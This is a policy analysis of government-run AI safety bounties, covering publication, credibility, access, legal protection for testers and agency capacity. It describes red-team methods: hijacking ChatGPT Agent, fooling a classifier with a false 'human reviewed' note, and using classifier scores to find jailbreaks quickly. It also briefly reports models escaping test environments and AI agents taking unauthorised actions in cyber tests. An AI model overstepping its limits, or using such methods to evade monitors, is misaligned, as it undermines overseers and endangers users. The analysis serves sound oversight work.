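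A safety bounty could give an intelligence service a similar supply. An attack that hijacks an email agent would be useful to a service whose targets use that agent. Hunters who suspected the operator of collecting attacks might post them online or sell them elsewhere, making the bounty less likely to find or publish flaws. The American charter, written for weaknesses in information systems, may not cover every such finding. It seems to cover a hijacked agent, but it is less clear whether it covers a chatbot that explains how to make a toxin.

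CAISI published evaluations of several Chinese models between September 2025 and May 2026. In June, officials including the national cyber director told it to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government implemented an executive order on AI security, the Hindustan Times reports. Officials also had it remove an announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to two of the officials responsible, asking them to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He noted that the order created a classified process for testing AI models' cyber capabilities and let the director of the NSA decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

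The centre had still not resumed publishing its research by 8 November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Some work has appeared since June. In October the company Scale AI released a chemistry benchmark it had developed with the centre, and in late November the centre asked for comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Outsiders could therefore read about testing methods, but not the centre's verdicts on new models.

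If CAISI had opened a bounty in May 2026, hunters and the public could reasonably have expected it to publish the results, but by the end of June they no longer could. Officials may have had good security reasons for the change, but a promise to publish is worth little if they can withdraw it during a bounty.

### Clearing a champion and condemning a rival

Results that suit the government are the hardest to believe. The more likely the government was to reach a verdict regardless of the truth, the less that verdict should change an outsider's mind.

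Suppose, using invented figures, that half of all models have a serious flaw. A government wants a domestic company to succeed, and it clears that company's model 95% of the time if the model is sound and 80% of the time if it is flawed. It condemns a foreign rival's model 95% of the time if the model is flawed and 60% of the time if it is sound.

| Verdict | Probability that the model has a serious flaw |
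|---|---|
| The government clears its champion | 46% |
| The government condemns its champion | 80% |
| The government condemns the rival | 61% |
| The government clears the rival | 11% |

The two convenient verdicts move the probability only slightly from 50%, while the inconvenient ones move it a long way. A government could produce this pattern without anyone lying, by testing its champion for a week and its rival for three months.

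CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek is an example of a government condemning a rival. The centre compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that model were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. Lutnick called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

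Lutnick's conclusion goes well beyond the measurements. A high rate of successful jailbreaks is a reason to add safeguards before using a model, whatever country it comes from. *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, a critical essay by Hartford, points out that the evaluation contains no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or data theft. Hartford makes open AI models, so he has an interest in their reputation, but readers can check this claim against the evaluation. CAISI was more cautious than Lutnick. According to MeriTalk, it said that the measurements "are known to have methodological limitations" and denied that it was declaring any model superior in general.

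DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, so outsiders can rerun a known jailbreak without trusting the US or Chinese government. They can't rerun the private benchmarks that CAISI used alongside public ones, but keeping those benchmarks private makes it harder for developers to tune models to them. An independent body could hold the private questions and confirm the scores.

The choice of models also matters, and CAISI's American models came only from OpenAI and Anthropic. In the first Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, where CAISI was a partner, hunters had a higher success rate against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro than against any of the three Chinese models. This later result is a reason to doubt that a comparison with four models can support a verdict on American and Chinese AI in general, though it does not refute the DeepSeek figures, because the two tests used different attacks.

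There is less public evidence about how CAISI treats leading American AI companies. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, but many of the results are not public. Transformer notes that OpenAI, in its published safety documentation for GPT-5.6, and Anthropic, in its documentation for Mythos and Fable, credit the UK institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with finding none.

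This could be a sign of leniency towards American companies, but there are other explanations. The UK's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. CAISI may also have reported flaws in private. The UK institute writes in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that both bodies have worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to find and fix vulnerabilities.

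### Who has reason to believe the result

A developer that works with a government's testers can judge their skill directly. OpenAI has pressed the administration to preserve CAISI's powers and has called for it to get more resources, which is evidence that a leading developer respects the centre's work. But a member of the public might wonder whether a company would lobby for a tester that caused it much trouble.

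Hunters care most about how the operator treats them. Keith Hoodlet received unexplained rejections even in the Pentagon's bias bounty. A foreign hunter may also worry about what an intelligence agency will do with her attack.

Foreign governments have the least reason to trust a result that suits the government that produced it. Chinese officials would be unlikely to accept an American official's claims about "adversary AI", but their own laboratories could rerun the public tests. An allied government might trust CAISI more, especially if the ally's own staff had taken part.

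Most people can't rerun the tests, so they have to judge the institution that ran them. The Associated Press reports that some critics fear the White House could soften CAISI's findings to suit the technology industry. Others think working closely with the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could be right, since a better-funded tester could measure more accurately but have less freedom to publish its results.

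### Safeguards

Five safeguards would help, but each deals with only part of the problem.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria fixed in advance | Moving the threshold after reports arrive | A threshold that favoured the champion from the start |
| Independent judges | Pressure on individual decisions | Pressure through appointments and budgets |
| Statutory duty to publish | Quiet suppression of results | Broad exemptions for national security |
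| Appeals for hunters | Wrongly rejected reports | Wrongly accepted reports, and flaws nobody found |
| Joint judging by several countries | Control by one government's interests | Interests that allies share, and delay |

Criteria work best if the operator applies the same ones to domestic and foreign models. It should publish the time limit, the number of attempts and the choice of comparison models before testing starts, so that it can't make the test easier for a domestic model.

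Independent judges need fixed terms and protection from dismissal, as the removal of CAISI's director after four days illustrates. Raji and colleagues suggest an oversight board for AI auditors, modelled on the one Congress created for financial auditors after the Enron scandal. The board could discipline auditors, stop them from selling other services to the companies they audit and require them to rotate between companies. The evidence on rotation is mixed, because a new auditor is less attached to the company but also knows less about it. A bounty could replace some judges each year and keep others who know the models.

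A law requiring publication has to let the operator withhold dangerous details, but it can still require the operator to list each withheld finding and name the official responsible for withholding it. It should also set a deadline for publication. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill before Congress when Transformer reported on it, would establish CAISI in law and raise its funding to $20 million. This would make the centre harder to abolish, but it could still keep its findings secret unless the law required it to publish them.

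Developers should be able to appeal too. When a government condemns a foreign model, the model's developer has the strongest motive to find errors in the test, and the operator could publish the developer's objections beside the result. Hunters and developers will mostly appeal decisions that hurt them, so the operator would still need to recheck a random sample of the other decisions.

When several governments judge a model jointly, the result depends heavily on the voting rule. Suppose three governments judge a flawed model independently. Its home government has an 80% chance of clearing it, and the other two each have a 30% chance. The model passes 7% of the time if all three must clear it and 43% of the time if a majority is enough. But requiring unanimity makes false alarms more common. If the home government wrongly condemns a sound model 5% of the time and the other two each do so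 10% of the time, the model fails 23% of the time under unanimity and 2% under majority voting. The governments could avoid choosing a rule by publishing their verdicts separately, which would let readers decide which government to discount.

Britain and the United States have already tested jointly, and both belong to an international network of public AI testing bodies. Close allies may share interests as well as methods, so their judgements would be less independent than in the example. A panel that included the rival's government would be more convincing but much harder to arrange, because each side would have to show the other its attacks.

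### State control or state funding

A government could pay an independent operator instead of running the bounty itself, an option that Levermore's report for Rethink Priorities also allows for. This would be closer to the arrangement in Gujarat, where auditors were paid from a central pool, reported to the regulator and had their work checked by separate colleges.

Formal independence would not be enough, because an operator that needs a new grant every year has a reason to please the ministry. An auditor who hopes to sell consulting services to a client has a similar incentive. Funding the operator for five years, with the prize money set aside in advance, would weaken its incentive to please the ministry.

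A private operator could be free of the government's conflicts of interest but still have commercial ties to the companies it tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale AI evaluated about 30 leading models on the chemistry benchmark it built with the US centre. Meta, which develops such models, bought a 49% stake in Scale in 2025.

Full state control helps with a few kinds of test. Government specialists may know the classified facts about weapons needed to judge whether a model's answer is dangerous, and they can work on models in secure facilities. For most other harms, an independent operator with long-term public funding and a legal duty to publish would produce more credible results than a ministry, because it could report an embarrassing flaw in a model that the government promotes or uses.

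US lawmakers have drafted a bill that combines the two. The Great American AI Act, not yet introduced when Transformer described it, would have CAISI license and oversee independent organisations that audit AI models, and would require leading developers to use a licensed auditor. If developers chose and paid their auditors, the licence alone would offer little protection, since Gujarat's pollution board had also certified the auditors who reported false passes.

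## What legal authority over developers adds: access, protection for testers, and repair

An operator with public money and independent judges still depends on the developer for access to the model, permission to attack it and any repair. A state can require all three by law from developers under its authority. Of the EU, the United States and Britain, only the EU had general powers over access and repair by December 2026. But its AI Act does not protect a hunter who attacks a model without the developer's consent.

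### Three levels of access

Most hunters attack a model through its public interface, where they see an answer or a refusal. A success proves that an ordinary user could do the same. A failure is harder to interpret, because a vague answer about a toxin, for example, may mean that safeguards blocked the details or that the model lacks them.

Testers can find out which by asking the same question of a version without safeguards, which developers call a "helpful-only" model. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a second use, in which government testers can develop an attack on an unprotected model, then refine it against versions with progressively stronger defences.

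Some testers also see internal monitoring signals, such as the score a classifier gives an exchange before blocking it or letting it through. Suppose an attack works only if the tester makes five choices correctly, each from ten options. On the public interface, she sees a refusal until all five are right, so she could need as many as 100,000 tries. If she can see the score, and each correct choice lowers it, she can work out the choices one at a time in at most 50 tries. Real attacks don't divide so neatly, but the example shows why seeing a score is much more useful to a tester than seeing only a refusal.

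Deep access affects how to interpret the results. A flaw that testers found in 50 tries with the scores visible might take a criminal 100,000 tries without them, so it may be less urgent than it looks. Finding no flaws with deep access is more reassuring than finding none through the public interface.

### What government testers found

In July 2025 CAISI, the US testing centre, worked with OpenAI to attack ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI got early access to the product, which helped it understand the architecture, and later attacked the released version. It found two new vulnerabilities that, in some circumstances, would have let an attacker take over the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

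CAISI at first thought the vulnerabilities were useless to attackers because of other protections. It then combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent, and together they worked about 50% of the time. The testers used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the vulnerabilities. They reported the vulnerabilities to OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

Britain's AI Security Institute had deeper access. From May 2025 it tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models, internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also disabled the system that bans accounts and, on request, switched off some defences so that the institute could test the others separately.

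The institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. These described universal jailbreaks against the monitoring system and faults in the product's configuration that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its policies and retrained some classifiers. The two teams met roughly once a week, and OpenAI built special configurations for further tests.

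CAISI's attack worked on the released product, so a skilled hunter might have found it without special access. The British findings depended more on access, and OpenAI acknowledges that malicious users would have found some of them much harder to discover. By the end of the testing, developing a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. A real attacker would probably have been banned before finishing one, as would a hunter in a bounty that offered no protection against bans.

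Anthropic's account describes similar work on its classifiers. In one attack, testers added a false note that a human had already reviewed the exchange, and the classifier let the exchange through. Another attack, a universal jailbreak, encoded harmful conversations. Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response, because a patch would have blocked only that jailbreak.

The developers wrote both accounts, and each had an interest in presenting the cooperation as a success. The AI Security Institute confirms that it received non-public tools and details of the safeguards but gives no figures of its own. Neither company compared the government teams with equally skilled testers who could use only the public interface. The accounts are therefore good evidence that deep access leads to useful findings, but weak evidence of how many of those findings a bounty would have missed.

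### How much of this a crowd could have

Each additional person with deep access increases the risk of a leak. If each tester independently had a 0.1% chance of leaking a helpful-only model's answers or the details of a safeguard, a team of ten would have a 1% chance of at least one leak. For 400 people, about as many as Anthropic invited to its first classifier bounty, the chance would be 33%. For the 2,000 in the 2025 agent red-teaming challenge, it would be 86%. Vetting would lower these figures but also leave fewer testers.

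Some kinds of access are safer to share than others.

| Access | What it adds | Who could have it in a bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface, with protection against bans | Attacks that need many suspicious attempts | Any registered hunter |
| Unreleased safeguards | Time to repair flaws before release | Invited hunters |
| Model without safeguards | A way to separate what the model knows from what the safeguards block | A small vetted group |
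| Classifier scores and monitors' reasoning | A much faster search for weak points | Mainly staff |

An operator could give a crowd of hunters some of the benefits of deep access without granting it. Hunters would attack the public version and submit their best attempts, including near misses. Staff would run these against the unprotected model, check the classifier scores, and tell each hunter whether she was getting closer. This would slow the hunters down and create work for the staff, but only a few people would see the sensitive material. An operator could also train a classifier to block a harmless topic, such as soap-making, and let everyone see its scores. Attacks that beat this classifier might also work against the real one.

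Anthropic sees bounties and expert teams as complementary, with bounties producing many varied reports and expert teams finding subtler attacks.

### Access by law in the EU

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and underlie products such as chatbots. The European Commission has had the power to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. Under *Article 92*, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model to check compliance when the developer's information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks across the EU. The office must first consult a board of member-state representatives. It can then demand access to the model, and a developer that refuses risks a fine.

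The Commission wrote more detailed rules to make this work. According to LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings*, the draft covered access to programming interfaces, source code, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and infrastructure. It also required developers to provide timely and effective access. The final version entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

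The AI Office began in late August by asking developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models already on the market. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the office can then conduct its own evaluation if the answers are insufficient. In November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said the companies had reported incidents but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that investigations were possible.

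The Commission's power to inspect a model before its release is less clear. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can do so. But the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, unless the tests take place in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts therefore doubt whether the Act covers the escapes. A Commission official told Euronews that the Act could apply if a model broke out of its test environment and affected the EU market. A bounty on unreleased models could raise the same dispute.

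Article 92 lets the Commission appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation, though it doesn't mention bounties. The experts must meet criteria for expertise and independence from developers. A bounty open to anyone does not fit this arrangement, because the Commission would have to appoint each hunter before giving her access that it had compelled. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the AI Office held on what qualifications outside evaluators need.

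The Commission could still run a bounty in two parts. The public would attack the released model through its ordinary interface, with the developer's permission, and appointed experts would use deeper access to reproduce the most serious findings. The first part would need no new power to inspect models, since the Commission has already paid for bounties on software it did not own. The second would need a legal ground under Article 92, such as a suspected systemic risk. One hijacked email agent might not be enough to establish that ground, but an attack that worked on every major agent might be.

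Hunters' reports could also start an inquiry without a bounty. The AI Office has opened a complaint tool and a channel for whistleblowers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), though neither offers a reward.

### Access by agreement in the United States and Britain

American developers give the federal government access to their models voluntarily. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, instructed officials to design a framework under which developers could ask whether a model counted as a "covered frontier model" because of its cyber capabilities. A developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order rules out using the section on this framework to create a mandatory licence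 or approval for new models.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that a White House official said in August that the framework was complete. It covers only hacking, so it gives no one access to test whether models are biased or help with biological weapons. It is also built around classified tests, which would be hard to combine with a public bounty.

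Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warns that the voluntary review periods and trusted-partner scheme could become expectations that developers feel obliged to meet. A company that wants government contracts may not want to be the only one that declines. Such pressure could get CAISI's staff access, but it gives bounty hunters no right to the same access.

British access also depends on agreements with developers. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to let the AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). The institute had tested the previous version, Mythos 5. Weeks earlier, it had reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in its cyber tests, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. Anthropic had since paused some outside cyber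 evaluations and tightened its controls. The incident shows that the institute could not require access. Neither side has explained the decision publicly, so it is unclear whether the company was avoiding scrutiny.

Legal power would have guaranteed the institute a copy of the model, but perhaps not much more. OpenAI's weekly meetings and custom configurations came from engineers who wanted the tests to succeed. A developer that resented an order could provide a poorly documented interface and answer questions slowly. The EU's requirement of effective access is meant to prevent this, but officials need considerable skill to recognise when access isn't effective. A state would do best to rely on voluntary cooperation where it works and hold the legal power in reserve.

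The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to covered models for review before release. The agency would have 30 days, which it could extend by another 30. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Josh Gottheimer, one of the bill's two sponsors, thinks outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. His bill would therefore give officials access, and a bounty would need separate provisions. The bill was still in committee in November.

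### What hunters risk

A developer can close the account of a hunter who attacks its model without permission, sue her for breaking its terms of service, or report her to the police. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, a 2024 memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argued that leading developers' terms prohibited safety research and so exposed researchers to bans and lawsuits. According to the memo, several companies had indicated that they would not change their policies until the government compelled them. Developers have since opened safety bounties that protect hunters who stay within the rules, but most general jailbreaks remain out of scope.

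The threat of prosecution comes mainly from computer-misuse laws, which legislators wrote to deal with break-ins. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids people to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer did not break this law when he searched a database in return for a bribe, because he was entitled to use the database. Similarly, a bounty hunter who asks a chatbot forbidden questions from her own account is probably not breaking this law. The risk is greater if she returns under another name after the developer has banned her, or if she hijacks an AI agent and it opens a stranger's mailbox.

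Since 2022 the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Act for good-faith security research, but someone testing a chatbot for racial bias can't be sure that this counts as security research. The June 2026 order adds to the uncertainty because it tells the attorney general to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to access a computer illegally, and its text contains no exception for good-faith testers. The order doesn't make lawful research illegal, but bounty hunters may not know whether their own work is lawful.

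Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access a crime. In CyberUp Campaign's *The question of defining 'good faith security research'* (2021), a group that wants to reform the Act reported that 80% of cybersecurity professionals had worried about breaking the law at work. Opponents of a legal defence for researchers had argued that nobody could define good faith. The campaign therefore asked British public bodies how they applied the phrase in their own disclosure programmes, and found four common criteria:

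- the researcher intends to improve security;
- she does no more than is needed to prove the flaw;
- she reports it promptly to the system's owner and does not disclose or exploit it otherwise;
- she does not damage systems or expose data.

The second criterion is the hardest to apply to AI models. A hunter can prove that a computer system is open to intruders without entering it, but she can't prove that a chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent without getting at least part of the explanation. A bounty's rules could tell her to stop after one agreed step, or to ask for a harmless substitute that the safeguards treat the same way.

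The replies also show how little protection a vague promise gives. The Office for National Statistics relied on a dictionary definition of good faith. The Ministry of Defence said that its policy did not permit anything inconsistent with the law, which doesn't help a researcher who fears that the test itself was illegal.

### Proposals for a safe harbour

In the open letter of March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates asked AI companies for a safe harbour for independent evaluation. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024) sets out the details. A legal safe harbour would commit a developer not to sue people who did good-faith research and followed its disclosure rules, and a technical one would commit it not to suspend their accounts for that research. To tell researchers from attackers, a developer could let universities or another independent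 body review applications, and it would let anyone it banned appeal.

The second commitment matters as much as the first, because a hunter who loses her account can't continue even if nobody sues her. It is also harder to keep. Automated systems ban accounts for the same behaviour that a jailbreak hunter needs to try, so the developer has to identify her account in advance or restore it quickly. Criminals also have reason to claim to be researchers. Registration would deter some of them, and the developer could keep monitoring the accounts without closing them.

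Longpre and a larger group extended the proposal in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They recommended standard forms for reporting AI flaws, with rules of conduct for researchers, and asked developers to open broad disclosure programmes that include a safe harbour. They also wanted shared infrastructure to pass each report to everyone affected by the flaw. A flaw in ordinary software often affects only one product, but a jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on several others, and the hunter may not know whom to tell. A government could run this service even if it had no power over the developers.

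A memo by Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre asked Congress for a bounty and a legal safe harbour. The defence act for fiscal 2024 already included an AI bounty for the Defense Department, but it covered only security vulnerabilities. Their draft would extend that bounty to "unsafe model behaviors". The draft keeps the 2023 bill's permissive wording and requires contracts to allow participation in the bounty only "as may be appropriate", which would let the department exempt a supplier that objected.

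To create the safe harbour, Klyman and colleagues proposed extending the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill that would protect research on social media. They also supported an exemption from the American copyright law that forbids bypassing technical protections on copyrighted works, but the Copyright Office declined to recommend it in October 2024. According to the memo, the exemption would not have been enough, because researchers could still face claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

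The memo is too confident in claiming that safety testing entails no additional risk because foreign adversaries will find the same flaws anyway. Some would, but a hunter who discovers a universal jailbreak could also leak or sell it to people who would never have found it. This risk is a reason to attach conditions to a safe harbour, and the memo itself limits protection to research that follows strict rules.

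### What a state can and cannot waive

A state can remove some of these risks by a promise and others only by legislation. It can't remove all of them.

| Risk to the hunter | What a state can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution | Create a legal defence, or tell prosecutors not to bring cases | Prosecutors in other countries |
| A lawsuit by the developer | Legislate against such suits, or exclude them in a government contract | Suits in foreign courts |
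| A closed account | Require developers to keep registered hunters' accounts open | Developers with no presence in the country |
| Claims by people whose data she exposes | Provide fictional accounts and data for the test | Real people harmed outside the test |

A promise from prosecutors is the weakest protection, because a later government can withdraw it. The Justice Department's policy also does not stop American states from prosecuting under their own computer-crime laws or companies from suing under the federal Act. A legal defence lasts longer. Belgium's, introduced in 2023, protects people who look for vulnerabilities without the owner's consent, provided they promptly report them to the owner and the national cybersecurity centre and do no more than necessary.

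A country's legal protection applies only within its own jurisdiction, but hunters often work across borders. Suppose a Canadian enters a British bounty and attacks a model on servers in Virginia. Britain can promise not to prosecute her, but its promise doesn't bind Canadian or American prosecutors. The developer's written permission would help her more, because in many countries the crime is unauthorised access, and permission from the system's owner removes the main element of the offence. Requiring the developer to give that permission, with the scope stated precisely, may be the most useful thing a state can do for foreign hunters.

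Even then, the developer can authorise attacks only on its own systems. A hunter who makes an agent send messages to a real hospital needs the hospital's consent too. An operator can avoid needing such consent by using simulated tools and fictional accounts, as the agent red-teaming challenge did.

### Requiring a response

OpenAI chose to fix the two vulnerabilities that CAISI found, and did so in a day. A state can require a response, although it can't order a developer to do something that nobody knows how to do. A workable rule would give the developer a deadline to reproduce the finding, then let it choose whether to repair the flaw, limit who can use the feature, monitor for attacks, withdraw the model or explain publicly why no action is necessary. The bounty's operator could reject a weak explanation.

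The EU has the strongest powers of this kind. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about it. The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The largest fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million.

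The AI Office would have to evaluate the model before a hunter's report could lead to any of these. The developer could reply to preliminary findings and see the case file. An operator that expects its results to support such a case should keep full records of each test, because lawyers will challenge a single transcript.

The American proposals mostly respond to disasters, or to the threat of one, and would do little for an ordinary bounty finding.

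| Proposal | What the government could do | Why a bounty finding might not count |
|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | Make release depend on carrying out the NSA's recommendations | The NSA carries out the review, and the developer may release the model if the government misses its deadline |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Order a slowdown or shutdown of a system | A covered incident must happen outside red-teaming or other structured testing |
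| Anthropic's draft bill | Ask a federal judge to halt a model | The risk must be near-term and exceed $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured |

The Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Department fine a developer $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). But the bill excludes incidents that occur during structured testing. If a participant in an official bounty made an agent attack a company's network, the department would have to wait for the same thing to happen outside a test before it could issue an order. The exclusion makes sense for a rule about reporting accidents, since developers might otherwise test less, but less sense for a power to prevent them.

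Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the third proposal, which Anthropic has shared privately with members of Congress. Its high threshold would protect developers, including Anthropic, from arbitrary orders. The draft would also require registered outside evaluators to report an imminent risk of this size to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. A bounty operator that registered as an evaluator could report its worst findings the same way.

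None of these proposals had become law by the start of December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and that another bill, the FRONTIER Act, was being reworked to expand safety incident reporting. The new Congress could move quickly or spend months deciding which committee is in charge.

A state could also stop short of requiring repair and only require developers to share what they already know. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report the results of red-teaming and bounties to governments, independent experts and other developers that also contribute reports. A government would then learn from private bounties without running one, but it would still depend on the developer's choice of what to test. President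 Biden's 2023 executive order required some developers to report red-teaming results, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, so a reporting requirement can be short-lived if it rests on an executive order instead of a statute.

### What "developed within a jurisdiction" means

Levermore suggested that governments run bounties on systems developed within their jurisdiction. This could mean systems trained there or systems made by developers based there. A developer may train a model in one country, have its headquarters in another and sell the model in many others. The EU instead applies its rules to developers that place a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Three cases show how much the choice of test matters.

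| Case | Place of training | Developer's home | Placing on the EU market |
|---|---|---|---|
| A domestic company trains a model in a data centre abroad | Not covered | Covered | Covered if the company offers it in the EU |
| A domestic company fine-tunes a foreign open-weight model | Only the fine-tuning | Only the fine-tuned version | Original covered if its developer offers it in the EU; the fine-tuned version may be too |
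| A foreign company's chatbot is popular at home | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if home is in the EU |

Whether a bounty covers a model should depend on where the developer is based, because a state can order a company within its jurisdiction to provide access and make repairs wherever the computers are. The place of training is a poor test because a company could escape the bounty by renting computers in another country, even though the same engineers would build the same model.

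In the second case, hunters can test the model without the original developer's cooperation because it is open-weight, meaning anyone can download it, but repair is harder to secure. A state can tell the domestic company to repair its own version, but the flaw may come from the original, which other companies will keep using. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Most fine-tuning uses far less, so the company that adapts a model for hospitals will usually not count as the developer of a general-purpose model.

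Levermore's wording fails most clearly in the third case. If half a country's schools use a foreign chatbot, its flaws matter more to that country than those of a domestic model with few users. Levermore evidently did not mean to exclude all foreign models, since his example of government access included two American companies that had made promises to Britain. A market test covers foreign models and fits the purpose of protecting a country's residents.

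The market test may not apply until a model goes on sale, by which time attackers can use it too. It can also miss models that a company uses only internally, and the July escapes happened during tests. A developer could keep its newest model out of a market with demanding rules. If a developer has no staff or assets in the EU, the Commission may struggle to collect a fine.

### Countries without a frontier developer

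Most countries have no company that builds the most capable models, so authority over domestic developers would give them almost nothing to test. They could instead apply their rules to any developer that sells in their market, but a small country has little bargaining power. If a foreign developer earns $5 million a year there and complying with the testing rules would cost it $20 million a year, it would do better to leave. If six such countries adopted the same rules and accepted a single set of tests, the developer would have $30 million a year at stake and a reason to comply.

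A government can also use its influence as a customer, as American legislators tried to do with their 2023 bounty bill. For example, it could buy a chatbot for its schools only if the contract let approved hunters attack the model and required the supplier to respond within 30 days. This works on foreign developers too, although a developer can refuse the terms and lose the contract.

Any country can offer rewards for flaws in open-weight models, protect its own bounty hunters from prosecution and tell its hospitals to stop using a model that fails. It can also look for flaws that testers in San Francisco or London are likely to miss, as Singapore did with languages. A government that found a serious flaw in a closed model could pass it to the AI Security Institute or CAISI, which have working relationships with the largest developers. The repair would still depend on the developer's goodwill,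 but the developer would probably respond faster to an institute whose earlier findings had proved useful than to an unfamiliar source.

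## Whether running bounties makes a government better at testing and regulating

Levermore suggested that running bounties would make governments better at regulating and stress-testing AI, but he didn't explain how. An agency's legal powers are of little use unless its staff can recognise a serious flaw and tell whether a developer has fixed it. Officials who commission a bounty may not gain these skills if contractors do all the difficult work.

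### The parts of capacity

An agency's capacity is what its own staff can do without relying on the judgement of a contractor or developer. It has four parts, and a bounty might build each in a different way.

| Part | How a bounty might build it | What would show that it had |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled staff | Officials reproduce and grade reports; the agency hires good hunters | Officials grade old reports more accurately than before |
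| Tested procedures | Real reports expose gaps in the rules for grading, payment and emergencies | The next bounty has shorter delays and fewer successful appeals |
| Knowledge of how models fail | Officials sort the reports into types of attack | The agency's own tests include types it had not tried before |
| Working relations | Developers and hunters deal repeatedly with the same officials | Developers answer faster, and good hunters return |

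An agency could directly measure whether running a bounty makes its staff better at testing. Suppose ten officials grade 50 old reports whose correct outcomes the agency already knows, and they get 60% right before a bounty and 80% after it. If colleagues who didn't work on the bounty improved from 60% to 75% over the same months, the bounty probably accounts for only about five of the 20 points. No government seems to have published such a comparison, so the evidence is indirect and comes mostly from what one department did after its first bounty.

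### Hack the Pentagon

Hack the Pentagon, the US federal government's first bug bounty, ran in 2016 and covered ordinary website flaws. The Defense Digital Service, a small technology team inside the Pentagon, got approval for it in January and signed a contract with HackerOne in March. From 18 April to 12 May, hunters could attack five public websites, including defense.gov, and the first report arrived after 13 minutes.

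According to the Department of Defense's *“Hack the Pentagon” Fact Sheet* (2016), 1,410 people took part and filed 1,189 reports, of which 138 described valid and unique flaws. The other 88% of reports earned no reward. The pilot cost $150,000, and about half went to the hunters, an average of roughly $540 per valid, unique flaw.

The US Digital Service's *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites* puts the cost at less than $1,100 per flaw. It adds that the department's earlier penetration tests had missed these flaws and that, by the department's own estimate, an outside firm would have charged more than $1 million for a similar audit. The bounty contract cost $150,000, which probably excludes the salaries of the officials who organised the bounty and repaired the websites.

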